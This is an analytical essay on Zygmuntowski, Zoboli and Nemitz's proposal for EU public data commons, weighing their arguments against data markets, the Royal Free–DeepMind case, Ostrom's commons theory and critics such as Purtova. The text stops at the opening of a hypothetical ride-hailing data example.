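# Zygmuntowski, Zoboli and Nemitz on public data commons and European values

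## The article, its authors and the four models it compares

Data governance means the rules and institutions that determine who may collect, use and share data, for what purpose and to whose benefit. Zygmuntowski, Zoboli and Nemitz (2021), in *Embedding European values in data governance*, argue that the European Union needs a new kind of institution for it, which they call public data commons. This is a trusted space for sharing data, set up in the public interest, where public bodies actively help look after the data. The proposal covers both personal data, which can identify a person, and non-personal data, such as readings from a weather station. Only personal data fall under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU law that gives people rights over data about them and sets duties for the organisations that process those data.

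Zygmuntowski, Zoboli and Nemitz start from two complaints. The first is that data is misused. Their example is the Royal Free, a British hospital trust, which passed details of 1.6 million patients to Alphabet's DeepMind Health with too little data protection and too little clarity about what the company would do with them. The second is that data is underused, because private firms hold data that would help to run public services, and the bodies that run those services rarely get it. They therefore ask which model of data governance creates the conditions for data stewardship (responsible long-term management of data on behalf of others) guided by European values and rights. To pass their test, a model must deliver both more protection and more sharing.

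Jan J. Zygmuntowski, an economist, was at Kozminski University in Warsaw and had written on platform cooperatives, online services that their users or workers own. Laura Zoboli, a legal scholar in the University of Warsaw's Department of European Economic Law, had worked on data sharing between businesses. The article gives Paul Nemitz's affiliation as the European Commission's Directorate-General for Justice and Consumers. He had been the lead director for the reform that produced the GDPR, and he retired from the Commission in 2025, according to the Tech Policy Press profile *Paul Nemitz*. He was therefore a serving Commission official when he co-wrote the article, which criticises a Commission proposal, the Data Governance Act, for relying too much on private value and market competition. He had also helped to build the regime of individual rights that the article argues is insufficient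 on its own, so that criticism is hard to dismiss as an outsider's. But a career public official might be expected to want a larger role for public bodies.

Internet Policy Review received the manuscript on 12 November 2020, accepted it on 4 February 2021 and published it on 30 September 2021. The Commission presented the Data Governance Act proposal on 25 November 2020, after the submission, so the authors added the passages that cite it during revision. They were still revising after acceptance, since they reply to a July 2021 text by the legal scholar Nadezhda Purtova. Their criticism of the Act concerns the 2020 draft and takes up only a few sentences near the end, and their case for public data commons does not depend on it.

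The article is one of ten research articles in a special issue, which the guest editors introduce in *Governing “European values” inside data flows* (Irion, Burri and colleagues, 2021). The contributors had presented drafts at an online workshop on 29 January 2021. The editors asked them how to make European values effective when data cross borders, not why those values deserve protection. Zygmuntowski, Zoboli and Nemitz take the same starting point and do not defend the values in their article.

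### European values as existing law

Zygmuntowski, Zoboli and Nemitz use "European values" to mean rights and values that already bind the EU and its member states, not a claim about culture or another ethics code for technology companies. These rights and values are set out in the treaties, the Charter of Fundamental Rights and the legislation beneath them, from anti-discrimination law to data protection. Irion and colleagues locate the values in the same texts. The three authors argue that Europe settled on these rights through procedures with more legitimacy than any current debate about AI ethics, so the task is to put them into practice rather than draft new catalogues. They cite the Charter of Digital Rights, which Portugal championed during its presidency of the Council of the EU, as an initiative to compare with the EU's existing Charter.

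Some of these values are collective. Human rights, the rule of law and democratic procedure include guarantees for groups and institutions as well as claims that one person can bring to court, and Article 2 of the Treaty on European Union also names equality, solidarity and tolerance. European values therefore cover more than privacy when applied to data. However, they give the authors little support for a particular institution, because Article 2 does not settle whether a public body, a cooperative or a firm should hold a hospital's records.

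Data protection is not absolute. European courts weigh it against other rights and interests, and the authors illustrate this with two rulings of the EU's Court of Justice that went opposite ways. In *Google Spain* (2014), the court sided with a man who wanted Google to stop listing certain content about him in its search results. His interest outweighed the company's economic interest. It also outweighed the public's interest in finding the content, because neither he nor the information was of public importance. In *Manni* (2017), a businessman wanted a commercial register to remove information about his former company's bankruptcy. He lost because the public's interest in consulting the register prevailed over his claim to erasure.

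The authors' argument requires that a public interest can override an individual's claim over data, and together the two rulings support this. But both cases concern how easily strangers can find information about one man, not a public body that pools data about millions of people and lets others reuse it. The authors do not claim that the rulings permit such pooling and reuse. They accept that a public interest can override data protection only through a parliamentary law that is necessary in a democratic society and proportionate to its aim, and they add that lawmakers who respect the Charter and the treaties are free to adjust the present balance.

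They see enforcement as the biggest weakness. The risk of non-compliance rises with the amount of data an organisation collects and the complexity of what it does with them, so regulators ought to be strictest with the largest collectors. Yet Zygmuntowski and colleagues write that the national data protection authorities had not agreed on common priorities, such as investigating the biggest collectors first and without waiting for a complaint. They also write that critics had shown in detail that central parts of the data economy were illegal, and that no effective enforcement followed. They give no count of investigations or fines and name no specific practice at this point, so readers have to take much of this on trust, although Nemitz at least was well placed to know.

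The authors infer from weak enforcement that Europe needs new "infrastructure" for rights. This inference is shakier than the diagnosis, because the obvious remedy for regulators' failure to act is better enforcement. An institution that stewards data needs some further justification. The authors look for one in the nature of data itself, and they begin by comparing existing models.

### Four models and a matrix

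Zygmuntowski, Zoboli and Nemitz take the four models from a 2020 survey, *Emerging models of data governance in the age of datafication*, in which Micheli, Ponti and two colleagues looked for alternatives to the way large platforms collect and exploit personal data. Three of the four researchers worked at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. The four read 72 academic articles, 16 book chapters, 63 reports and policy documents and 22 project websites, all in English and mostly about Europe, and they acknowledge that the selection was not fully systematic. Their models are ideal types, which exaggerate certain traits for clarity, and a real project may mix several.

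Under personal data sovereignty, individuals control their own data and decide who gets them. Digi.me, for example, let people gather their data from different platforms and control what third parties received. Data collaboratives are partnerships in which organisations, mainly businesses, exchange data. In the Connected Citizens Program, city governments supplied real-time information on roadworks and closures, and the navigation app Waze supplied traffic reports from its users in return. In a data cooperative, people voluntarily pool their data for mutual benefit, as the members of the Swiss health data cooperative MIDATA do. In public data commons, public bodies gather and steward data from citizens and companies. The survey's nearest example is Barcelona, which experimented with procurement clauses that oblige service providers to give the city council any data of public value. When Micheli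 and colleagues wrote, this model existed largely as small pilots, and private companies took part voluntarily.

Zygmuntowski, Zoboli and Nemitz arrange the four in a two-by-two matrix.

| | Individual, rights-based control | Institutional, trust-based control |
|---|---|---|
| Private, growth-driven value | Personal data sovereignty | Data collaboratives |
| Public, welfare-driven value | Data cooperatives | Public data commons |

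The columns show who controls the data and how. Data subjects, the people the data describe, control it through legal rights such as those in the GDPR. Data controllers, the organisations that decide why and how to process personal data, use contracts, monitoring and checks on access, all of which depend on the institution's credibility. The rows show whether the sharing benefits a particular party or the public at large. Zygmuntowski, Zoboli and Nemitz add that public gains often benefit individuals too in the long run, so the rows mark an order of priority more than a strict choice.

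In their survey, Micheli and her co-authors compared the models on five dimensions: the stakeholders, their goals, the value they draw from data, the mechanisms they use, and reciprocity, meaning the balance of power between the parties over access and use. The matrix in the 2021 article drops reciprocity as a separate dimension and keeps only two, who controls the data and who receives the value, on the ground that goals and mechanisms derive from these.

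The authors also renamed two of the models. "Data sharing pools" became "data collaboratives" to match other literature. "Public data trusts" became "public data commons" because, they explain in a footnote, data have the properties of a commons. In choosing that name, they assume a conclusion that they argue for only later, using the economist Elinor Ostrom's theory of shared resources. In the survey, Micheli and her co-authors had listed data commons among the mechanisms of data *cooperatives*, many of which publish their data under open licences. The renaming shifts the idea of a commons from associations of citizens to public authorities.

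The 2021 article makes a smaller change to personal data sovereignty. In the survey, the model's first aim is self-determination, and people might share their data for research as readily as for money. In the article, individuals "decide on selling their information", which makes the model look like a data market from the start. The survey partly supports this reading, since its authors also thought the model leaves the commercial treatment of data unchallenged. But they recommended none of the four models over the others and wanted to combine all four. Zygmuntowski, Zoboli and Nemitz accept that some combination may be possible in theory, but they choose a single model.

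### Are data cooperatives under individual control?

The bottom-left cell looks wrong. Zygmuntowski, Zoboli and Nemitz classify the cooperative under individual control, although it is an association that decides by vote.

Part of the explanation lies in another source for the matrix, *The new ecosystem of trust*, a 2019 paper by Geoff Mulgan and Straub for the British innovation foundation Nesta. One of its axes runs from data that people share by choice to data they must share or cannot avoid sharing. Cooperatives belong at the voluntary end, next to personal data stores, because each member consents. Nesta placed both on the side of private value, but the 2021 article moved cooperatives to the public side. MIDATA fits the public side better, because its *Frequently asked questions* rule out dividends or any other financial compensation for members and account holders.

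MIDATA's rules are harder to fit into the matrix because they provide for two kinds of control. Members decide case by case whether to share their health data with researchers, according to MIDATA's *My Data*, and an ethics board they elect reviews the researchers' requests. The general assembly votes on the articles of association, the board of directors and the auditors, according to MIDATA's *Become a member*. The two kinds of control are separable in practice, since someone who leaves the cooperative loses the vote but can keep using a personal data account without restriction.

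Later classifications disagree with the matrix or support it only in part. *Mapping the landscape of data intermediaries* (Micheli, Farrell and colleagues, 2023), a Joint Research Centre report with the same lead author as the 2020 survey, labels data cooperatives "collective". It uses "individual" only for data trusts and for tools that help one person manage their own data. It excludes data commons as a different concept that assigns different kinds of rights over data. *Data protection beyond data rights* (Duncan, 2023) also treats cooperatives as a form of collective governance, but one that builds on individualist data rights.

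Duncan's description suggests the best defence of the placement. Cooperatives belong on the left if the columns show where control originates, since their power comes from rights that each member holds and chooses to pool. They belong at least partly on the right if the columns show who makes the decisions. Zygmuntowski, Zoboli and Nemitz explain the columns as data subjects on one side and data controllers on the other, which fits the first reading, although the heading "individual" suggests the second.

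The choice of reading affects the argument for public data commons. The authors want trust-based institutions that serve public welfare, and only one cell in their matrix offers both. On the second reading, a cooperative like MIDATA also offers both, through its assembly, elected ethics board and ban on dividends. The first author may have moved some way towards this view. MIDATA lists a May 2026 study of the cooperative, *Paradox of data commons*, by Jan Oleszczuk-Zygmuntowski, apparently the same person. The authors' remaining objection is that cooperatives do not grow large enough to rival the big platforms. The 2020 survey likewise found only a few small examples. But this describes how cooperatives have fared, and their place in the matrix does not show whether a public institution would do better.

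## The argument against treating data as a market good

Zygmuntowski and colleagues choose among the four models by elimination. They first attack the idea that data are commodities, which counts against leaving control to individuals who hold and sell their own data. They then argue that data policy neglects the public interest, which counts against sharing for private gain. Of the four models, only public data commons escape both objections. The authors do not number their premises, but the first critique runs roughly like this:

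1. Data are records of people, workplaces, machines and nature. Most of them arise as by-products of life and work, and nobody made them in order to sell them.
2. Putting a price on data cuts them off from the people and processes behind them, so a buyer can profit from the record and ignore both.
3. A right to sell one's own data leaves this separation in place and only changes who gets paid.
4. One person's data also reveal things about other people, so the market price is too low and people part with too much.
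5. Individual rights are therefore necessary but not enough, and people also need an institution that represents them together.

### Polanyi's fictitious commodities

The first three premises go back to the economic historian Karl Polanyi, who called land, labour and money "fictitious commodities" in *The Great Transformation* (1944). Land and labour are bought and sold like cloth, though nobody produces land or human beings for sale. In Polanyi's account, this separated work and land from the social ties that had sustained them, until societies pushed back with labour law and other protections. Zygmuntowski and colleagues see the same thing happening again on digital platforms. Industrial data, for example, depend on the workers who run the machines, and those workers depend on households and communities that trade in the data leaves out.

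Zygmuntowski, Zoboli and Nemitz also worry that people who manage their data as an asset end up commodifying themselves, and that favours become transactions. They quote Kerry and Morris of the Brookings Institution, who warn that a market in data could bring "another form of the tyranny of fine print", because any online purchase would also involve a sale of data about the purchase.

The premise that data are not produced for sale is weaker than it looks. Credit agencies and market researchers collect data in order to sell them, and many by-products, such as a sawmill's sawdust, are ordinary goods. Labour was special for Polanyi because an unchecked market in it wrecks lives, so the case against a data market depends on showing harm, which the origin of data does not do. Polanyi's history also does not lead directly to public stewardship. Europeans still sell their labour, within limits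 set by minimum wages, working-time rules and collective agreements, and one could read the GDPR as a limit of the same kind. Zygmuntowski, Zoboli and Nemitz reply that the rights it grants guard against misuse but do not "break from the fictitious commodity form of data". This reply persuades only readers who already accept that treating data as a commodity is itself wrong.

### Ann, Ben and the price of data

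The claim that one person's data reveal others stands on firmer ground. Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022), in *Too Much Data*, model a platform that buys data from users in order to predict what each of them is like. Zygmuntowski and his co-authors cite the 2019 working paper. In the model, the price that the platform has to pay a user is

price = (value she puts on her privacy) × (what the platform knows about her if she sells − what it knows if she does not)

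The more other people have revealed about her, the smaller the difference in the second bracket, and the less she can charge for her data.

In an invented example, Ann and Ben each value their privacy at 10, and a firm values full knowledge of each of them at 6. If neither person's data revealed anything about the other, the firm would buy from neither, which is the right result because the data are worth more to Ann and Ben than to the firm. But if Ben's data reveal 80% of what the firm wants to know about Ann, the firm can profitably pay him 10, because it gets information worth 6 about him and 4.8 about her, or 10.8 in all. Ann loses 8 and receives nothing. The total loss of privacy is 18, against a benefit to the firm of 10.8. Ann's asking price also falls from 10 to 2, because she has only a fifth of her privacy left to protect.

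The firm can do even better if Ann's data reveal as much about Ben. It offers each of them 2, and each accepts because they expect the other to accept. The firm then pays 4 for information worth 12, while Ann and Ben lose privacy worth 20. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that the platform can steer its users to the outcome it prefers, and in their two-person case it does so. When the two users' traits are almost perfectly correlated, both sell even if each values privacy at nearly four times what the information is worth to the platform.

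Low prices are therefore weak evidence of how much people care about privacy. *Can we have too much data*, a plain-language account of the model on VoxEU, makes this point against studies that infer indifference from users' low willingness to pay for protection. The model proves that such a market can go wrong, but it does not measure how often real ones do. In the model, the market works well if the people who value their privacy most have data unrelated to anyone else's.

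Zygmuntowski and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from this research than it supports. They write that "only the presence of a mediator (third-party authority) would improve efficiency". In the abstract of the 2019 working paper, Acemoglu and his co-authors propose mediated sharing as a scheme that improves efficiency, without ruling out others, and in the journal version they discuss several:

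- A tax tailored to each person's data sales would produce the best possible outcome. They call it impractical, because the tax authority would need an enormous amount of information.
- A uniform tax high enough to close the market helps when the market does more harm than good overall. In other cases it may block useful sales.
- Users could decide whether a platform may use other people's data to target them, which might remove some or all of the harm.

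In the example, a tax of more than 4 on each sale would end the trade. The mediator would also end it by collecting everyone's data and removing whatever reveals information about people who do not want to sell. The firm would then learn nothing about Ann from Ben's data, so it would offer him at most 6, and he would refuse.

Even the mediator gives limited support to the first critique, because it works inside a market where people still sell their data, at a price that now covers their loss of privacy. In the model, the mediator need not be a public body, but everybody must trust it completely, and Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that they leave this problem aside. The economic premise therefore justifies some collective check on individual sales but does not settle whether data should have a price at all.

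The economists' complaint that people share too much data is also hard to reconcile with Zygmuntowski, Zoboli and Nemitz's wish for more sharing. The two are compatible only if one distinguishes the data people give to platforms from the data platforms share with others. The second critique is about the data platforms keep to themselves.

### Private gains and public gains

Most debate about data sets privacy against profit. Zygmuntowski and colleagues think that this misplaces the conflict, and their second critique can be put in four steps:

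1. Data in private hands could improve health care, security, environmental policy and other things that benefit people at large.
2. European law already lets an important public interest override an individual's data protection, under conditions.
3. The firms that control such data have no general duty to share them for public purposes, and often have reasons not to.
4. The main conflict is therefore between private gains, whoever receives them, and public ones, and a model of governance has to put the public ones first.

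The GDPR lets a body process personal data for a task in the public interest, and leaves much of the detail to the member states. It also allows the use of personal data without consent to fight an epidemic such as COVID-19. Zygmuntowski, Zoboli and Nemitz see a drawback in this arrangement: because national laws differ, protection is uneven, and an organisation may keep its processing inside one country to avoid complications. They accept some variation where the interests at stake differ, as in employment or the freedom of the press.

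Economists who are friendlier to markets also find that firms share too little data. Jones and Tonetti, in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, point out that any number of firms can use the same medical records or driving data at once. Society may therefore gain a great deal from wide use, even after allowing for privacy, but a firm that fears new competitors may hoard its data. Zygmuntowski and colleagues add that a company can cite data protection or security to refuse access when its real aim is to keep an advantage. They grant that the GDPR makes sharing harder, since both sides need a legal basis for any personal data in a mixed database, but they think companies now have tools good enough to separate personal from non-personal data.

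Their remedy is business-to-government data sharing, which gives public bodies access to data held by private firms. They also call this "reverse PSI", because the EU's rules on public sector information (PSI), now in the Open Data Directive, let firms reuse government data. In 2020, an expert group appointed by the Commission had recommended a strategy for such sharing. France already required private actors to open certain data of public interest, such as data produced under public contracts and commercial data needed for official statistics. The French example supports a legal duty to share more than it supports a new institution, since a statute can give a statistics office access to commercial data without a commons.

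### The Royal Free and DeepMind

Zygmuntowski, Zoboli and Nemitz's leading example of failed governance is the transfer of 1.6 million patients' details to DeepMind. The Royal Free hospital trust handed over identifiable records in October 2015 and kept up a live feed until September 2017, according to Pitt-Payne and Kosmin (2024), the barristers who later represented the patients in court. DeepMind used the records to develop Streams, an app for detecting acute kidney injury. Zygmuntowski and colleagues describe the affair as a leak of value to Google and repeat a speculation from an earlier book Nemitz co-wrote that Google bought DeepMind partly to get the health service's data. Google bought the company in 2014, the year before the transfer, so the speculation is hard to credit without further evidence.

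In its *Royal Free* statement (2017), the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection authority, found that the hospital trust had broken the Data Protection Act, partly because it had not properly told patients that it would use their data in the test. Kwon reported in *Google's DeepMind, UK's NHS Criticized for Sharing Data* that only the health service had broken the law. The regulator treated the hospital as the controller of the data and DeepMind as a processor acting for it. It imposed no fine and let the Streams app continue while the hospital fixed the problems, as the law firm A&O Shearman explains in *ICO investigation into the Royal Free's use of patient data*. Royal Free London later published an audit, required by the ICO, in which the law firm Linklaters concluded that the hospital's use of the app was lawful and that DeepMind used patient information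 only to provide it. The worry about commercial use had some basis, because Google and DeepMind had a contractual right to use the data for wider purposes than patient care, according to Pitt-Payne and Kosmin.

In 2022 one patient, Andrew Prismall, sued Google and DeepMind on behalf of all 1.6 million patients, as Tobin (2024) recounts in *Google Defeats UK Privacy Lawsuit Over Medical Data Deal*. The High Court struck out the claim in 2023, and the Court of Appeal dismissed the appeal on 11 December 2024. To sue together, the patients all needed "the same interest". But whether someone can reasonably expect privacy depends on their circumstances, and the judges saw no realistic prospect that every one of the 1.6 million could establish that expectation. They added that a class claim of this kind would always be "very difficult to bring".

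That ruling came three years after the 2021 article and supports its argument better than the original scandal does. A regulator had found a breach affecting 1.6 million people, but they could not get a joint hearing on whether the companies had misused their information, because English law required each person's claim to be considered separately. Zygmuntowski, Zoboli and Nemitz describe this gap in individual rights, although the case concerned an English claim for misuse of private information and did not decide anything about the GDPR. The scandal itself is an awkward example for them, because the organisation that broke the law was a public body looking after data for a public purpose, and they want more data to be managed this way.

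### Data as labour, data markets and voluntary sharing

*Should we treat data as labor?* (2018), by Arrieta-Ibarra, Lanier, Weyl and two colleagues, proposed treating data as the product of work, so that platforms would pay the people who supply it and unions of data workers would bargain on their behalf. Zygmuntowski and colleagues reply that, as inequality grows, ownership "means little if the owned property is sold on uneven terms". They accept that unions and similar go-betweens were designed to correct those terms, but object that the scheme, while sharing out the money more fairly, "still does not question the commodification of data".

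The first half of this reply is convincing against individuals who sell alone, but much weaker against a union. If Ann and Ben bargained together, they would ask for at least 20 and the firm would offer at most 12, so the bad deal would not happen. If each valued privacy at only 4, they would sell for between 8 and 12, and everyone would gain. A union can therefore solve the problem that Acemoglu and his co-authors identified, provided that everyone the data reveal information about is a member. That is demanding, because the people Ben's data expose may live anywhere and never have heard of the union. This difficulty gives Zygmuntowski, Zoboli and Nemitz a better argument against data unions than commodification does.

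In *Privacy for Sale*, Dworczak, Perego and Veldkamp (2026) make the newest economic case for a market. They compare a ban on selling customers' data with two alternatives. Under what they call anarchy, sellers cannot credibly promise to keep data to themselves. In a data market, such promises are enforceable, so a seller can offer a cheap version of its product to customers who let it pass on their data, and a more expensive private version. A ban can hurt customers, since a seller that loses the income from data may charge more. The results depend on whether the customers who would pay most for the product also mind data use most. If they do, and the link between the two is weak enough, the market leaves nobody worse off than anarchy. If they mind data use less than others, the market leaves nobody worse off than a ban.

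Dworczak and colleagues also find that data markets tend to benefit the poor if willingness to pay for the product rises with income, because the cheap version lets more people buy. This goes against the assumption that unequal sellers must lose from a market. But their main model has a single consumer, so it leaves out the harm on which the economic part of the first critique rests, that Ben's sale can expose Ann. Their market also depends on someone enforcing the sellers' promises, which Zygmuntowski, Zoboli and Nemitz say European regulators do badly.

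The case for voluntary sharing is that consent respects people's different attitudes to privacy, and that firms may put less effort into collecting data they must hand over. Zygmuntowski and colleagues respond mainly by pointing out that sharing for public purposes was still marginal in Europe when they wrote, which they attribute to a lack of trust and common standards. Low uptake is a fair reason to try compulsory sharing, but it is not a basis for deciding which data to include.

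### Public institution or regulation?

Zygmuntowski, Zoboli and Nemitz draw much of the support for their second critique from regulation. They cite the German competition authority's 2019 ruling that Facebook had abused its dominant position by making broad data collection a condition of using its network. They also cite proposals to require access to data where control of it keeps competitors out, and to require impact assessments before anyone runs an algorithm on shared data. None of these measures needs a public body that stewards data. Market failure shows at most that someone should intervene, and the intervention could be a tax, a ban, a duty to share data or a public institution.

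An institution has an advantage over a statute where nobody can write the rule in advance. A statute can require a company to supply figures for official statistics, but it can hardly list every future research project that might deserve access to hospital records combined with data from several companies, or specify how much each project would expose people who never agreed. Someone has to decide such requests one at a time, and there is a good case for making the decision-maker answerable to the public, because the data cover people who cannot opt out of being revealed by others. This supports public stewardship for pooled, sensitive data with many possible uses, a narrower domain than Zygmuntowski and colleagues have in mind.

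When Zygmuntowski, Zoboli and Nemitz introduce public data commons, they write that the economist Mariana Mazzucato "rightly asks" why the public's data should not belong to "a public repository that sells the data to the tech giants". This raises a problem of consistency, because a repository that sells data treats them as a commodity. It changes who sells the data and who receives the money, which is exactly what they criticise data unions for doing.

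Zygmuntowski, Zoboli and Nemitz could answer that they object to price as the *only* rule for who gets data. Elsewhere they want the cost of access to depend on who is asking and for what purpose, and they want licences that return some of the gains to the public. A public repository could charge Google a fee, forbid certain uses and refuse other buyers altogether, much as a state charges for radio frequencies but restricts how buyers use them. This position is sensible, but it weakens their first critique, which dismisses data unions and well-regulated markets for leaving commodification untouched. Those can also attach conditions to a sale. They would have to argue that a public seller sets better conditions, but a repository that relied on sales for its budget would have a reason to sell too much.

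## Data as a shared resource and the design of a public data commons

Zygmuntowski and colleagues argue that data are a commons, in the technical sense that comes from Elinor Ostrom's work on shared resources, rather than a commodity. This claim matters for their design because they borrow Ostrom's rules for running a commons.

### Fisheries and other goods

Excludability is how easily the holder of a good can keep other people from using it. Subtractability is how much one person's use reduces what is left for everyone else. Ostrom treated both as matters of degree, and together they give four kinds of goods.

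| | Use leaves less for others | Use leaves as much for others |
|---|---|---|
| Hard to keep people out | Common-pool resource (a fishery) | Public good (national defence) |
| Easy to keep people out | Private good (an apple) | Club good (a toll road) |

A fishery is a common-pool resource because it is hard to keep boats out, and a fish that one boat lands is gone for the others. Suppose a stock of 1,000 tonnes grows by 200 tonnes a year. Ten boats can each land 20 tonnes a year indefinitely. If each lands 30, the stock shrinks by 100 tonnes in the first year, leaving fewer fish to breed in the next. But a skipper who cuts back alone mostly leaves more fish for the other nine boats.

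*Thinking of data as an economic good* (Purtova and van Maanen, 2022) recounts how economists came to think about this problem. Garrett Hardin, who made the "tragedy of the commons" famous in 1968, saw private property and government control as the two solutions. Ostrom's field studies showed that users could also govern a resource together. She drew eight design principles from such cases, including clear boundaries and penalties that start small.

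### What misuse of data uses up

Many analysts can copy the same weather readings without using them up, whereas each fish taken from a fishery leaves fewer for others. Zygmuntowski and colleagues accept this difference, but they stretch the meaning of subtractability to cover any overuse that endangers the system a resource depends on. They describe two ways this happens with data. Misuse harms people's rights, and people then lose trust in digital systems. Dominant firms also capture the innovations and business insights that data make possible, and eventually whole markets, so others gain less from the same data.

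Charlotte Hess and Ostrom, who studied scholarly knowledge as a commons, argued that new technology for capturing a public good can turn it into a common-pool resource that needs protection. Zygmuntowski, Zoboli and Nemitz adopt this idea. They think intellectual property did this to knowledge and surveillance technology has done it to data.

The point about trust is the stronger of the two. In fishery terms, people's willingness to supply accurate data is the stock, and the records are the catch. Purtova and van Maanen report that Priscilla Regan made a similar argument in 2002. She argued that people who resent the trade in their information withdraw from it, which leaves the remaining information incomplete or inaccurate. If a hospital leaks its files and patients start to hide symptoms, next year's records are worse for every researcher.

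Even careful fishing depletes the stock, but analysing data doesn't use them up. The danger comes more from how people use data than from how many people use them. *Sustaining Open Data as a Digital Common* (2022), which applies Ostrom's principles to communities that share open data, similarly argues that natural commons have to limit consumption, while digital commons have to encourage people both to use data and to supply them. A data commons therefore needs rules about purpose and conduct, and quotas like those that protect fisheries would mostly be a waste.

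### Is it the nature of data?

The legal scholar Nadezhda Purtova separates two meanings of "data commons" in *Important questions to answer before talking of "data commons"* (2021). The term can mean that data are a common-pool resource, which is a claim about their properties, or that people should hold data in common, which is a political demand. Purtova objects that researchers who make only the political demand often borrow Ostrom's principles, which belong to the claim about properties. She allows that the principles may carry over to a limited extent, since both meanings involve problems of cooperation. But she doubts that data are a common-pool resource, because using them does not deplete them.

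Zygmuntowski and his co-authors explicitly choose the claim about properties. They reply that Purtova ignores the far-reaching consequences of using data unsustainably. This answers her only if the consequences fall on the data themselves. In a later article, she and Gijs van Maanen argue that they do not, and that privacy, trust or some other interest of the people concerned deteriorates instead. They add that Zygmuntowski and his co-authors never convincingly show that current practices make data worse. In the hospital example, it would help to measure how much patients withhold after a scandal and how much this damages the records.

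Purtova and van Maanen also dispute that data are hard to keep from others. A company can encrypt its data or charge for access, so they classify data as a club good, like the toll road. The earlier complaint that firms withhold valuable data weakens the case made by Zygmuntowski and his co-authors, because firms could not withhold data if exclusion were difficult. Their best defence is that excludability depends on who is excluding whom. A platform can easily shut out its rivals, but Ann, in the example of the two data sellers, could not stop the firm from learning about her once Ben had sold his data.

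Zygmuntowski, Zoboli and Nemitz insist that "the nature of data" makes data a common-pool resource, however people manage them. Yet they also write that the outcomes of data use "contribute to rivalry in a capitalist economy", which attributes the rivalry at least partly to the economy. If a law made a dominant search engine share its records with competitors, the records would be unchanged but the firm would capture less of the gain. Loss of trust likewise depends on who misuses data and whether regulators stop them. But one person's data can reveal things about another however the market works, and a cooperative, a ministry or a start-up could all learn from them in this way. This is a better reason for collective governance than subtractability, and it holds even if use doesn't deplete data as fishing depletes fish stocks.

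Purtova and van Maanen would keep the commons framework but apply it to something larger. People would first decide what needs sustaining, such as privacy or scientific knowledge, and then work out which people, organisations and data it depends on. Purtova did this herself in 2017, when she described a resource made up of people, platforms and data and gave subtractability a broad meaning. Zygmuntowski and his co-authors cite that work in support and often write about the "data ecosystem", so the two sides are closer than their exchange suggests. If the ecosystem is the resource, most of the objection about depletion no longer applies. But people then have to make a political choice about what to protect, because the nature of data no longer settles it.

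Purtova and van Maanen also raise an objection that is harder to answer. Economic models of goods exist to secure the supply of a good, so they expect that treating data as the good will produce more data rather than, say, better privacy. They kept this conclusion in the published version, *Data as an economic good, data as a commons, and data governance* (2024), where they grant that commons thinking helps to frame digital problems as ecologies. In the glossary entry *Data commons* (2024), van Maanen, Charlotte Ducuing and Tommaso Fia similarly warn that using the word "data" tends to turn social problems into technological ones. A public data commons avoids this problem only if its rules also cover what people do with the data.

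### From "are commons" to "should be commons"

Zygmuntowski soon put less weight on the claim about properties. In *Data Commons Primer*, a policy paper for the think tank Open Future, Tarkowski and Zygmuntowski (2022) distinguish "structuralists", who hold that data are commons, from "functionalists", who hold that they should be. They want advocates to use both arguments, which they compare to the wave and particle descriptions of light and matter. They still call data subtractable, but accept that some data, such as public statistics, work as a public good.

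The comparison with physics is too reassuring, because "data are commons" is a factual claim that could be false. If it is, the political argument has to stand alone, and it may well be able to, since it appeals to the rights and needs of the people whom data describe. The *Primer*'s defence of the factual claim is weak, particularly on excludability. Tarkowski and Zygmuntowski point to the cost of gatekeeping and to the innovation that society loses when others cannot reuse data. Lost innovation is a reason not to exclude people, but it does not make excluding them difficult. The economist Joseph Stiglitz made this distinction when he wrote that excluding people from knowledge can be inefficient even where it is possible.

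In the *Primer*, Tarkowski and Zygmuntowski choose not to start from Ostrom's design principles, because they think policymakers need rules designed for data. They instead propose nine principles on access, collective governance and public value, which avoids Purtova's complaint about borrowed principles. The *Primer* calls supporters of grassroots and state-led schemes "fellow travelers". It treats public data commons as one of seven forms, including data cooperatives and data trusts, whereas Zygmuntowski and his co-authors had chosen a single model in 2021.

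### The design

Zygmuntowski and colleagues present the design of their public data commons in a diagram and in a table that covers four issues.

| Issue | Main problem | Ostrom's principle | Proposed tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Secure computing; leaks | Clearly defined boundaries | Sending algorithms to the data; differential privacy; federated storage and learning |
| Value | Benefits that bypass the public interest | Match between benefits and costs | Funding for innovation with a public mission; licences that return gains to the public |
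| Control | Unequal power among stakeholders | Collective choice | Collaborative governance; consensus on strategic decisions |
| Access and exclusion | Detecting malicious intent; choosing sanctions | Monitoring; graduated sanctions | Algorithmic impact assessments; audits of access; rising fines and denylists |

The privacy tools all aim to let people learn from data without getting a copy of it. One approach is to run the algorithm where the data is stored and release only the answer. Differential privacy adds random noise to the answer, so that it reveals very little about any one person. In federated learning, several organisations train a model together while each keeps its own records.

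Treating a technical barrier against leaks as the boundary of a data commons is a narrow reading of Ostrom's principle of boundaries. The boundary of a fishery also determines who may fish, but a barrier against leaks does not determine who belongs to the commons.

The table uses five of Ostrom's eight principles. It omits low-cost ways to resolve conflicts, outside authorities' recognition of the users' right to organise, and nested layers of governance for large resources. Zygmuntowski and his co-authors do not explain the omission, which is strange because they cite research on data sharing among scientists in which a few projects ran into serious conflict. They list a lack of recognition of the right to organise among the causes. Nested governance appears only indirectly, in their suggestion that national data repositories could form a European federation.

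The commons would also exercise data rights on people's behalf as a public service, so someone who wanted to correct an error would not depend on the goodwill of the company holding the record.

A public data commons differs from open data because it restricts who may use data and for what purpose. Zygmuntowski and colleagues worry that large companies absorb open projects, citing Microsoft's purchase of the software platform GitHub and Elsevier's purchase of SSRN, a repository of research papers. Their model is closer to a data trust, in which an authorised manager has a legal duty to act in the interest of particular beneficiaries. But a trustee for 5,000 diabetics owes loyalty to that group, while those running a public commons also have to consider everyone else and may decide against the diabetics.

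Zygmuntowski, Zoboli and Nemitz intend public bodies to be facilitators and custodians that set and enforce rules, not owners. Other stakeholders would take part in governance, partly to stop a dominant public body from rigging the system. This arrangement fits badly with the data-selling repository they borrow from Mazzucato.

Artificial intelligence is a minor part of the proposal. Zygmuntowski, Zoboli and Nemitz expect the commons to enable the public sector to shape "socially beneficial AI", but they do not explain which systems it would build or who would provide the computing power.

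### Trip data from a ride-hailing firm

In a hypothetical case, a city planning night buses wants to know where people travel after midnight. A ride-hailing firm has the best records but refuses to share them because they show where its business is strong.

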